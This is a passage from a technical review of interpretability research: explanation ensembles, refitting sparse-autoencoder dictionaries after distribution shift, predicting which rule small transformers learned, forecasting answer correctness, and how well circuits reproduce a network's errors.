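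Li tested the method on data about bank customers who might leave, survival after transplants, and clicks on the live-streaming platform of Kuaishou, a Chinese company. On the streaming data, accuracy in predicting clicks was 75.5% with one explanation, 76.5% with ten and 77.1% with 50. Using 100 brought no further gain.

Two of the streaming tests changed the data between training and testing. Li trained on a sample in which half the cases were clicks, then tested at the platform's natural rate of about 28%. The AUC fell only from 0.842 to 0.833. Separately, training on earlier data and testing on later data gave an AUC of 0.839. Both changes are mild, and neither deliberately breaks the link between a cue and the answer. Li ran these checks only on the full method, so they don't show that a set of explanations degrades less under a shift than a single one does.

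One objection is that the theorem also applies to the combined explanation, since it is itself a single explanation. Li replies that independent explanations err on different inputs, so the combined explanation fails on fewer inputs as more are added to the set. The benefit depends on how independent the errors are. If three explanations each err on 20% of inputs independently, a majority vote errs on 10.4%. If all three make the same errors, the vote still errs on 20%, and adding more explanations that share those errors won't help.

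Li's explanations vary in their wording and in the columns they use, but all come from the same data and usually from the same language model. If every training scan with a lesion also has a mark, 50 explanations might agree on the mark, or on the lesion, because that rule is the simplest to state or the one the language model is most likely to produce. Agreement makes it less likely that the result came from one prompt or one random choice, but it isn't evidence against an error that the shared data would cause in every explanation.

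Using such a set to diagnose an existing network raises another problem, because Li defines a faithful explanation as one that is close to the true relationships in the data. The explanations in a set could all correctly identify lesions as a sign of pneumonia while the classifier being diagnosed follows the mark. They are evidence about that classifier only if they predict its answers, including its wrong ones.

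Li's opening example is similarly ambiguous. Several kinds of model, all with low error on simulated credit scores, gave different estimates of how much each factor mattered, and they disagreed about whether late payments or credit use mattered more. Li takes this as a reason to distrust any single explanation, but the models may really have weighted the factors differently. The example shows that an explanation of one accurate model may not describe the data or another accurate model, which is a different problem from having several explanations of the same network.

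Disagreement within a set of explanations may be more useful for diagnosis than agreement. If half of them predict "pneumonia" for a healthy scan with the mark and half predict "healthy", the researcher has found an input worth testing without knowing in advance which cue to suspect. This works only if at least one explanation differs from the rest, so researchers would do better to vary the training data and the methods than to collect more explanations of the same kind.

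### Refitting features to new data

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, try to repair an explanation after the data changes. They study sparse autoencoders and a related method, transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. Both methods use a "dictionary" that gives each feature a direction, and rebuild the network's activity by adding the directions of the active features, each weighted by the feature's strength.

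Researchers fit the dictionary to familiar text, so on other text much of the network's activity may lie along directions that the dictionary represents poorly. To measure this mismatch, Lim and colleagues compare the subspace spanned by the dictionary's main directions with the subspace spanned by an equal number of directions that carry the most activity on the new text. They call the distance between the two subspaces the faithfulness gap, which is zero when the subspaces coincide. They prove that the gap sets upper and lower limits on how much more activity is lost by keeping only the part in the dictionary's subspace than by keeping only the part in the other. Both limits quadruple when the gap doubles.

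The method first rotates the dictionary towards the directions active on the new text, then adjusts the individual directions to rebuild the activity more accurately. It does not change which features a text activates, or how strongly. It needs about 2,000 samples of activity from the new text and no labels. For GPT-2 it took half a second, whereas retraining the explainer took about 39 minutes.

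They tested the method on web text written after each model's training data ended, on financial filings, and on prompts designed to make a model state falsehoods. The table compares the original dictionary with the adapted one. "Effect of removal" is a normalised measure of how far the model's score for its prediction falls without the 32 most important features. Higher is better. "Added loss" is how much the model's prediction error changes when the explainer's reconstruction replaces the real activity. Lower is better.

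| Model and explainer | New text | Effect of removal: original | Effect of removal: adapted | Added loss: original | Added loss: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, transcoder | later web text | 1.017 | 1.494 | 0.0281 | 0.0167 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | financial filings | 1.025 | 1.618 | 0.0201 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | misleading prompts | 0.737 | 0.963 | 0.0473 | 0.0014 |
| Pythia-1.4B, transcoder | later web text | 1.091 | 1.354 | 0.0278 | 0.0269 |
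| Pythia-1.4B, transcoder | financial filings | 0.828 | 1.652 | 0.0300 | 0.0230 |
| Pythia-1.4B, transcoder | misleading prompts | 1.021 | 1.693 | 0.0354 | 0.0276 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sparse autoencoder | misleading prompts | 0.789 | 0.794 | 0.0652 | 0.0602 |

The adapted dictionary did better in every row, and in most comparisons it matched or beat dictionaries retrained on the new text. The gain was very small on Llama, the largest model.

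However, the geometric gap is a poor substitute for the other tests. With GPT-2 and the misleading prompts, the rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to zero but also reduced the effect of removal from 0.74 to 0.44. The full method left a gap of 1.59 but raised the effect to 0.96. So a dictionary can cover the right part of the network's activity and still assign the wrong directions to its features.

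A mismatched dictionary can also reverse an interpretation. For one prompt where GPT-2 predicts "American", Lim and colleagues measured how much more three features favoured nationality words than unrelated words. The result was −0.55 with the original dictionary and +1.39 with the adapted one, although the features were equally active in both. Someone using the original dictionary would have concluded that these features worked against the prediction. This is a single example, but it shows why a feature's name needs to be checked again after adaptation: its estimated effect on the output may have changed even though the same texts still activate it.

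Better scores on these tests don't show that the dictionary can be used to diagnose a wrong rule. Removing the chosen features tests whether they matter to the output, and the added loss is an average over the new text. Neither measures agreement on contrast inputs. Financial filings differ from web pages in many ways, but an intended rule and a suspected wrong one may still give the same output on most sentences in the filings.

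The method also needs samples of the new data, and a researcher who has new scans could just run the classifier on them. Adaptation is more useful when those scans have no diagnoses, because the researcher then can't tell which of the classifier's answers are wrong. A dictionary that fits the new scans may still help the researcher find a cue worth testing.

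## Can internal patterns reveal which of two rules a network learned?

Internal patterns can often reveal which rule a small transformer learned, but the best evidence comes from comparing many networks and is much weaker for any single one. Friedman and colleagues showed that simplified models can fail to match a network on unfamiliar bracket strings. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) also used brackets but set an easier goal. They tried to use a network's attention on familiar strings to predict which of two rules it would follow on unfamiliar ones.

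### Counting brackets or nesting them

Networks were trained to label strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In the training data? |
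|---|---|---|---|
| (())() | valid | valid | yes |
| (()( | invalid | invalid | yes |
|)( | valid | invalid | no |

No string can satisfy the nesting rule and break the counting rule, so these are the only cases. The researchers tested each network on 1,000 contrast inputs, which are strings of the type in the last row. A network that classifies them all as valid is using the counting rule, and one that classifies them all as invalid is using the nesting rule.

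The study used 270 small transformers with one, two or three layers. They also differed in the number of attention heads, the random starting point, the order of the training data and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the parameters small. All of them labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but their labels for the contrast strings varied widely. Sixty-six networks labelled every contrast string valid, 28 labelled at least 90% of them invalid, and only three followed the nesting rule without exception. None of the one-layer networks learned the nesting rule.

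### Heads that track violations

A position in a string is a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In "())(", only the third position is a violation. A network that checks nesting must somehow account for violations, whereas one that counts brackets needs only the final totals. Li and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads that separate violations from other positions.

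A head counts as hierarchical if, at the end of the string, it attends either more to every violation than to any other position, or less to every violation. It must do this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. Many invalid training strings contain violations, so researchers can identify these heads without any contrast inputs.

Nearly all hierarchical heads were one of two types. A violation-detecting head consistently favours violations. A sign-matching head favours violations if the string ends on one, as in "()))", and the other positions if it doesn't, as in "())(((". Of the networks with a hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both.

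Among the two- and three-layer networks with a hierarchical head, 96% labelled more than half of the contrast strings as the nesting rule requires. However, only 68% of the two- and three-layer networks that did so had such a head, so treating a missing head as a sign of counting would wrongly implicate about a third of these networks. Classifying the heads by their attention on the contrast strings themselves lowered the two figures to 94% and 53%.

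Li and colleagues also tested the prediction on held-out networks. In the first test, they fitted the predictors to 150 randomly chosen networks and tested them on the other 120. In the second, they held out all the networks that shared one combination of depth and weight decay. The table gives the AUC for telling nesting networks from the others.

| Predictor | Random held-out networks | Held-out training settings |
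|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar networks were available for comparison, the training settings predicted the rule better than anything inside the network. For a new combination of settings, the training settings were almost useless, but the heads still helped. Part of the 0.85 comes from easy cases, because the one-layer networks have no hierarchical heads and never nest. The second test excludes these cases because it can only score settings that produced both kinds of network, so 0.73 is a better measure of how much the heads add.

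The five statistics, which include how much attention goes to the end of the string and the size of the largest attention weight, don't measure violations. Since they predict the rule slightly better than the heads do, the heads' predictive success doesn't confirm that these networks check nesting by tracking violations.

### A sign that works against the rule

To test whether the networks use these heads, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Judged by the nesting rule, networks with violation-detecting heads then made more errors on the contrast strings, while networks with sign-matching heads made fewer. Both types of head are associated with nesting, but the sign-matching heads seem to suppress it. The pattern was the same when Li and colleagues ablated one head at a time or replaced each head's attention with its average.

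A sign-matching head may indicate that the network has information about depth, even though the head makes violations harder to detect. Hierarchical heads never appear in the first layer, which suggests that they depend on information about depth that earlier layers have computed. If so, a sign-matching head would show that the network has this information. But every contrast string ends with equal totals, so on those strings the head attends to the positions that are not violations. Spreading its attention evenly would make the violations easier for the rest of the network to detect.

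The reversal holds for heads that Li and colleagues classified by their attention on the contrast strings. But when they classified heads on familiar strings, as a forecaster would have to, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings switch to detecting violations on the contrast strings. So the heads used for the forecast only partly overlap with the heads that suppress the rule.

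Ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had large effects on the contrast strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24, so a network that barely changed on familiar strings could still change a great deal on the contrast strings. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate for the ablated ones on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. If so, an ablation that changes nothing on familiar data is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. The same caution applies to the earlier ablation of the head that focused on corner text in chest X-rays.

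### Forming questions in English

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. Each had six layers and about 19 million parameters, and they differed essentially only in their random seeds. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because the two are the same word in every training sentence. They are different words in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The first rule then produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while the second produces the correct question, "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

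The sign here was an attention head in the first three layers that puts more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine networks had such a head, and 76% of them favoured the correct rule on unfamiliar sentences. Of all the networks that favoured the correct rule, 85% had such a head. In held-out tests the AUC was 0.76.

These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 networks, or 67%, favoured the correct rule. Finding the head raises the probability that a network favoured the correct rule from 67% to 76%, and failing to find it lowers the probability to about 40%. A researcher who checked one network for the head would therefore still be unsure which rule it had learned.

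The familiar data are also not enough to justify the head's name. The main auxiliary is always the first one in those sentences, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would qualify just as well. The neuron that could stand for "doctor" or "male" has the same problem. The head predicts the rule because of what other networks with such heads did, so the prediction can work even if nobody knows what the head represents.

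Ablating these heads changed the networks' preference for the correct rule by less than one percentage point, and all 59 networks still handled familiar sentences perfectly. Ablation therefore didn't cause the reversal seen in the bracket task. The heads may be by-products of learning the rule, or backup components may have compensated for their loss.

### Where the forecast comes from

Both experiments needed a set of networks whose rules the researchers already knew. Training many networks on the brackets showed that hierarchical heads usually occur in networks that learned the nesting rule, but the researchers needed the contrast strings to identify those networks. A researcher with a single network and no contrast inputs could find the same head but couldn't tell how strong the evidence was for one rule over the other.

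Some networks also followed a rule that nobody expected. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 labelled contrast strings valid if they began with an opening bracket and invalid otherwise. They did not use this rule on familiar strings, where it would have accepted half of the invalid ones. On familiar strings they were as accurate as every other network, and their behaviour did not reveal the rule.

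Many one-layer networks seem to judge strings by their first symbol early in training. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit from that phase survives in these 18 networks, suppressed on familiar strings but active on others. Weight decay would normally remove it, and no one-layer network trained with weight decay ended up with this rule.

None of the 18 networks had a hierarchical head, so a researcher choosing between counting and nesting would have concluded that they count. About 55% of the contrast strings begin with a closing bracket, so these networks called about 55% of them invalid. That score alone would make them look like networks that nest about half the time. The researchers identified the rule by grouping networks by their answers on each string and noticing a cluster whose answers were nearly identical.

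In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) tested a different way to predict accuracy across a population of networks. They extracted a circuit for each category of image in different visual styles. A network scores highly if its circuit for "dog" stays similar across styles and differs from its circuits for other categories. Across 48 image classifiers, the rank correlation between this score and accuracy on unfamiliar styles was 0.88. The best of three measures that compare internal activity reached 0.58.

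This ranks networks by how well they cope with a new style, but it does not identify the rule any of them follows. The proof that the ranking becomes reliable as researchers sample more styles also assumes that more accurate networks have higher scores. Banerjee and colleagues tested this assumption experimentally, again on networks whose accuracy they could measure.

### Predicting whether one answer is right

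In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied one network at a time, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and predicted whether each of its answers was correct. They argue that the best predictors are features the model uses to produce its answers.

Their first method, counterfactual simulation, starts with familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. The researchers propose an algorithm for the task and use distributed alignment search to find the model activity that holds the algorithm's key intermediate value. In the John-and-Mary task, this value is whether the name that isn't repeated comes first or second.

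Suppose the model now reads a sentence with unfamiliar names and answers with the second one. The researchers copy the activity that should hold "second" into a run on a familiar sentence about Alice and Bob, where the right answer is Alice, the first name. If the activity clearly holds "second", the answer should change to Bob. They average the results over several familiar sentences. The more consistently the answers change as the algorithm predicts, the more likely the model's original answer is to be correct.

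Value probing takes less computation because it requires no patching once the researchers have located the activity. They train a simple classifier to distinguish "first" from "second" in that activity, using only familiar prompts that the model got right. On a new prompt, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the likelier value. The model has probably computed a clear position if the score is 0.98, but a score of 0.55 means that the activity lies near the boundary between the two values and the answer is doubtful.

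Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two kinds of baseline. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own output. The other is a correctness probe, which they trained on the model's activity to separate right answers from wrong ones. They tested the methods on five tasks. For each task, they changed the prompts in two ways that left the task the same but made the model less accurate. The table gives the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones under one of these changes per task. For confidence, it shows the best of four variants. The correctness probe reads the last token of the prompt.

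| Task | Change to the prompt | Confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| Which name isn't repeated? | names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| Which country is a city in? | both examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
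| Multiple-choice exam questions | extra option, "The correct answer is A" | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. The correctness probe did very well on familiar prompts, but on the price task its AUC fell from 0.955 to 0.627 when the currency changed. Value probing was less consistent and usually did worse than counterfactual simulation. Confidence also did clearly better in one case that the table omits, the Harry Potter task with longer passages, by 0.931 to 0.860.

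Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried both methods on a new problem. Two language models judged whether programs they had written were correct, and the methods were used to predict when those judgements could be trusted. When the programming language changed, both methods had an average AUC of 0.728 for Qwen3-Coder-30B, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary correctness probe and 0.643 for confidence. For gpt-oss-20b, neither method was significantly better than the best alternative.

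The methods did less well when the set of programming problems changed. Campos and colleagues fitted them to algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical programming tasks, and both did worse than chance on Qwen3-Coder. Even when only the language changed, their advantage came mainly from identifying problems on which the model's judgements are often wrong. Among programs for the same problem, they were little better than the ordinary probe at picking out the wrong judgements. The advantage that Huang and colleagues found is therefore real, but it depends on the model and on the kind of change.

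### Must a predictive sign also be a cause?

Huang and colleagues claim that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. Taken as a general rule, this claim conflicts with the bracket experiment, where heads that suppress nesting are still a sign of it. An early version of the bracket study, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), had already challenged the idea that explanations of behaviour must rest on intervention. Li and colleagues describe their position as instrumentalist, which is close to the pragmatic view of explanation.

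The measurements don't conflict, because the two studies make different comparisons. Li and colleagues compare many networks to find out which rule each one follows. A by-product of learning the rule can be enough for that, whether or not it affects any answer. Huang and colleagues compare many answers from one network, so they need something that changes when the network stops computing the answer properly, which rules out a by-product that is present on every prompt.

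A feature that causally influences a model's answers may still be a poor predictor of whether they are correct. Huang and colleagues found some activity in early layers that controlled the model's answers when patched but predicted their correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these values easily whether its final answer is right or wrong. Campos and colleagues found a starker case in gpt-oss, where patching a small part of the activity in some layers produced the intended judgement more than 90% of the time. The same activity predicted whether the judgement was right no better than a random selection of equal size.

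It is still better to look for features that cause the network's answer, because a probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property of interest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Such a spurious cue may fail on new data for the same reason that a hospital's mark fails at a new clinic. A feature that produces the answer has at least one connection with the behaviour that doesn't depend on how the researchers chose their data.

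The features a probe can use to read information from a network may overlap very little with those that influence the network's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that uses a language model's activity to predict whether a statement is true. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among the features with the strongest estimated influence on the model's answer. Removing the shared features changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The experiment did not test which features would better predict behaviour on unfamiliar data.

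### Diagnosing a single network

Suppose a hospital buys one scan classifier and has no contrast scans. Li and colleagues' approach could help if other hospitals had already tested many similar classifiers and found an internal pattern that was common among those that followed the mark. Finding that pattern in the hospital's classifier would then change the odds that it follows the mark, as the heads did in the question task. But if the hospital had to train and test those similar classifiers itself, it would need the contrast scans it lacks.

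Counterfactual simulation doesn't need a population, but it can fail exactly when the learned rule is wrong. For example, a researcher might search the small network that outputs s, the mark, for activity that represents "lesion present" on its training scans. The researcher will find the activity that represents the mark, because lesions and marks always occur together in those scans. When the network is then given a healthy scan with the mark, it wrongly outputs "pneumonia". If the researcher copies the activity into a run on a healthy unmarked scan, that run also outputs "pneumonia", which matches the network's output for the marked scan. The method therefore gives the highest possible score to the wrong explanation, that the network detects lesions.

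The score would be zero if the researcher took the expected output from the patient's true condition, but a researcher who knew the condition would not need to predict whether the answer was right. Value probing has the same weakness, since the activity for the mark is perfectly clear. Huang and colleagues designed both methods for a model that has a sound way of solving the task but sometimes fails to apply it. The methods can detect signs of that failure, but a network that consistently applies a wrong rule may show none.

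Lee and colleagues suggest looking for input changes that do not affect a network's internal activity, because networks with such invariances often perform better on unfamiliar data. This could work on a single network, but someone still has to choose which changes to try.

A recent test on language models is also discouraging. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour and tests explanations of it by editing the prompt. AI agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity predicted the effects of these edits no better than agents that only read the transcript. Better tools might improve the predictions, but for now this result is a reason to check whether an internal pattern helps predict anything that a careful reader couldn't predict from the network's ordinary behaviour.

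## Do circuit explanations account for a network's mistakes?

Circuit explanations mostly do not account for a network's mistakes, and many circuits reproduce its right answers far better than its wrong ones. This is a problem for diagnosis because the ordinary inputs a network gets wrong can serve as contrast inputs that nobody had to build. In the earlier example of a classifier that always follows the hospital's mark, the explanation "it judges by the lesion" matched 99% of the classifier's answers. The other 1% were its mistakes, which were the only evidence that it had learned the wrong rule.

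### Agreement on right and wrong answers

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026, preprint) scores circuits separately on the network's right and wrong answers. Correct agreement is the share of the network's right answers that the circuit reproduces, and error agreement is the share of the network's wrong answers that it reproduces. A circuit that corrects the network's mistake counts as a failure, because it is meant to explain the network, not to do the task well.

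Their main test uses GPT-2 small and the John-and-Mary task (indirect object identification). One sentence reads "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right continuation is Sara, but GPT-2 gives Courtney a higher score. It scored the wrong name above the right one in only 884 of 100,000 sentences.

Zhang and colleagues tested the original hand-built circuit and circuits from three automated search methods, ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. When they replaced everything outside a circuit with average activity, all four kinds of circuit matched between 97.3% and 99.5% of GPT-2's right answers. The table shows how well they matched its errors, and what changed when the replacement activity came from another sentence (resampling).

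| Circuit | Faithfulness, averages | Errors matched, averages | Right answers matched, resampling | Errors matched, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 0.956 | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Choosing between the two names at random would match half of the errors, so most of these circuits do worse than chance on them. All three automated searches were designed to match GPT-2's probabilities over its whole vocabulary, including on sentences it got wrong, so they had no built-in preference for right answers. The best search, EAP-IG, kept 6,498 connections, about a fifth of the total.

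### How an average hides the errors

Since GPT-2 is right 99.1% of the time, a circuit that always gave the right name would match 99.1% of GPT-2's answers but none of its errors. Faithfulness scores are no better at detecting this failure. Suppose GPT-2 prefers the right name by 3 points on 99 sentences and the wrong name by half a point on one, so its average preference for the right name is 2.965. A circuit that prefers the right name by 3 points on all 100 sentences misses the only error, but its faithfulness is 3 ÷ 2.965 = 1.01, which is almost perfect. This assumes that the average preference is zero when everything is ablated.

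A score above 1, such as the 1.486 for Edge Pruning, means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the network does. Such a circuit will tend to choose the right name even where the network chooses the wrong one, so a score above 1 is not necessarily a success.

In an earlier workshop paper, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which a circuit's probabilities were furthest from the network's. On the John-and-Mary task, the average divergence over a million trials was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64. The worst sentences often involved a "kiss" or a "necklace", and they guessed that romantic objects activate parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit. However, the sentences used only eight objects, and the replacement activity often came from a sentence with a different object, which may have caused some of the divergence.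 A circuit for another task, completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year, did much better, giving the same top answer as the network even in the ten worst cases.

### Are the errors just rare or close?

The rarity of errors can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also extracted circuits from larger models answering multiple-choice science questions. Google's Gemma-2-2B got 38.4% of one question set wrong, so the search had many errors to work with. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

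Another possibility is that networks make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, so any small disturbance could change the result. To test this, the researchers paired each error with a right answer that the network had preferred by a similarly small margin. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, this reversed the gap between right answers and errors. A circuit with 2% of the connections matched 80.0% of all right answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the close right answers. It did poorly on close calls whether or not the network was right.

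On the John-and-Mary task, however, the gap between right answers and errors remained in all twelve combinations of circuit and ablation. When averages replaced the rest of the network, the hand-built circuit matched 94.9% of the close right answers and 14.8% of the equally close errors. If leaving out the rest of the network only added random noise, the circuit should have matched about the same share of each.

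The docstring task provides an exception in the other direction. A small four-layer network completes a function's documentation by naming the next argument from 14 candidates, and it is wrong about 35% of the time. With averages as replacement values, an EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of the network's errors and 65.6% of its right answers. So a circuit can reproduce mistakes as well as right answers, though this one missed about a third of each. With replacement values optimised to keep the circuit's output close to the network's, agreement on errors fell to 60.0%, and agreement on right answers was about 30 points higher. A narrow gap between the two rates can also mislead. Resampling cut the hand-built docstring circuit's gap from 41.3 points to 8.2, mainly because the circuit stopped reproducing right answers.

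When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-2's errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On 100,000 sentences, that would mean matching about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer correct answers. A search on equal numbers of errors and correct answers had a similar effect. For a multiple-choice task in Qwen-2.5, adding a fixed bonus to each answer letter improved both kinds of agreement, but this adjusts the circuit's output without explaining how the network makes its mistakes.

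### Putting the mistakes back

Zhang and colleagues next looked for the parts of GPT-2 that the hand-built circuit was missing. The circuit consists of 26 attention heads, each at a particular position in the sentence. They searched 3,574 further combinations of head and position, using gradients to pick promising candidates, and then ran each enlarged circuit on the training sentences. They scored additions higher for raising error agreement, and penalised them for size and for reducing correct agreement by more than half a percentage point.

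The final version of the circuit had 63 additions. On 26,000 held-out sentences, its agreement with GPT-2 rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the 225 that GPT-2 got wrong and fell from 99.34% to 98.93% on the rest. This means the circuit reproduced 137 more of GPT-2's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers.

A larger circuit might match more errors just because it contains more of the network, so the researchers built random extensions with the same structure. These matched between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors. The researchers also shifted the original circuit's scores towards the repeated name by a fixed amount, until its agreement with GPT-2's correct answers was as low as the repaired circuit's. The shifted circuit matched only 20.4% of the errors, so the 63 additions supply something specific to the sentences that GPT-2 gets wrong.

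The repair's harm to correct answers is less certain. On another 5,200 fresh sentences, the repair lowered correct agreement by 0.85 points, more than the half point the researchers had allowed. At that rate, it would lose about 219 right answers in 26,000 sentences, more than the 137 errors it corrected.

### How the wrong name wins

Zhang and colleagues used the repaired circuit to trace the source of the 137 recovered errors. In the original account, "name mover" heads copy a name to the output, and "inhibition" heads steer them away from the name that appears twice. Some of the added heads bring in information about the object, such as the bone, which changes what the inhibition heads pass on. The name movers then attend more to the repeated name and copy it. When the researchers patched only the altered inhibition signal into the original circuit, that circuit gave GPT-2's wrong answer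 on 120 of the 137 sentences.

To test the role of the object, they replaced what the added heads read from the object word with what those heads read from an otherwise identical sentence about a "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they repeated the swap while holding the inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the inhibition heads, but some does not. It is unknown which property of the word matters.

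In a smaller share of errors, five heads in the first layer alter how the network represents the right name. The name movers then retrieve that name less, while heads that lower the score of whatever name they attend to retrieve it more. Patching this altered representation into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

The object should not affect who receives it, so its influence is a small departure from the intended rule. The hand-built circuit omits the heads that carry information about the object, so it gives no reason to suspect this influence. Anyone can now check for it without a circuit by changing "bone" to "snack" in the sentence and running GPT-2. The traces cover only one circuit, one task and the errors that the repair recovered, and a quarter of the held-out errors remain unexplained. Zhang and colleagues present error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient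 test of an explanation, since a circuit could give the same wrong answer as the network for a different reason.

### Does a changed answer show what a neuron carries?

Tracing an error to the object word depends on interventions inside the network, which can also mislead. For example, in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a pilot-scale preprint by a single author, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right letter's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced the lead by 24% on ten new questions.

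The model depends on the steady activity of these neurons, but the experiment found no sign that this activity carries information about Paris. When the experimenter replaced it with values from other capital questions, the margin barely moved. The neurons were almost equally active whatever the question, typically deviating by 0.12 from an average of around 2.5.

Miller and colleagues illustrate the general point with a tiny network whose weights come from a known program. At each position in a text, the network computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zeroing the connection removes this information and breaks the computation, so the connection seems essential, yet it seems irrelevant when its activity is replaced with activity from another text, because nothing changes. Both results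 are correct, because zeroing tests whether the network needs the information and replacement tests whether it matters which input the information comes from. Search methods had appeared to fail on this network because the answer key was based on zeroing while the searches used replacement. Once the two matched, all three methods found the right circuit.

For a scan classifier, each way of replacing neurons' values can lead to a different wrong conclusion about the network. If zeroing a group of neurons lowers the pneumonia score, a researcher might call them lesion detectors when they only supply a signal that every chest scan produces. Swapping in values from other scans guards against this mistake but, like averaging, can fail to show that the network relies on the hospital's mark if every scan carries it.

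### Twelve neurons, or four of them

The same preprint reports a second experiment, prompted by a demonstration in which the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a larger Qwen model. The model then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. The new experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. The experimenter ran three small models on the easier question of who the main character is, then patched the activity of 12 neurons from that run into the run on the full question.

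The patch made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases across the three models, while patching random neurons never did. The experimenter could test all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons, and the full group was rarely necessary to change the preference. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the preference had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

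Like many circuits, these subsets were often not unique. Among the questions where the full group worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it was larger. A preference with a small margin is plausibly easier to change in several ways, but this finding is exploratory because the experimenter chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.

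Unlike the capital-city neurons, these 12 neurons do seem tied to the content, since they had much weaker effects on other questions. But patching in their activity from an unrelated two-step question also typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin. So part of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba", and we can't separate the two from a changed answer alone.

### Right answers by an unused route

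An intervention can also produce the predicted answer through a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs, as in the earlier dispute over "interpretability illusions". Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily patching creates unnatural states. Suppose a network's natural activity for one class fills a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that several common methods push activity off its natural distribution in practice. This is harmless if the shift doesn't affect the rest of the network, but misleading if it activates a dormant pathway.

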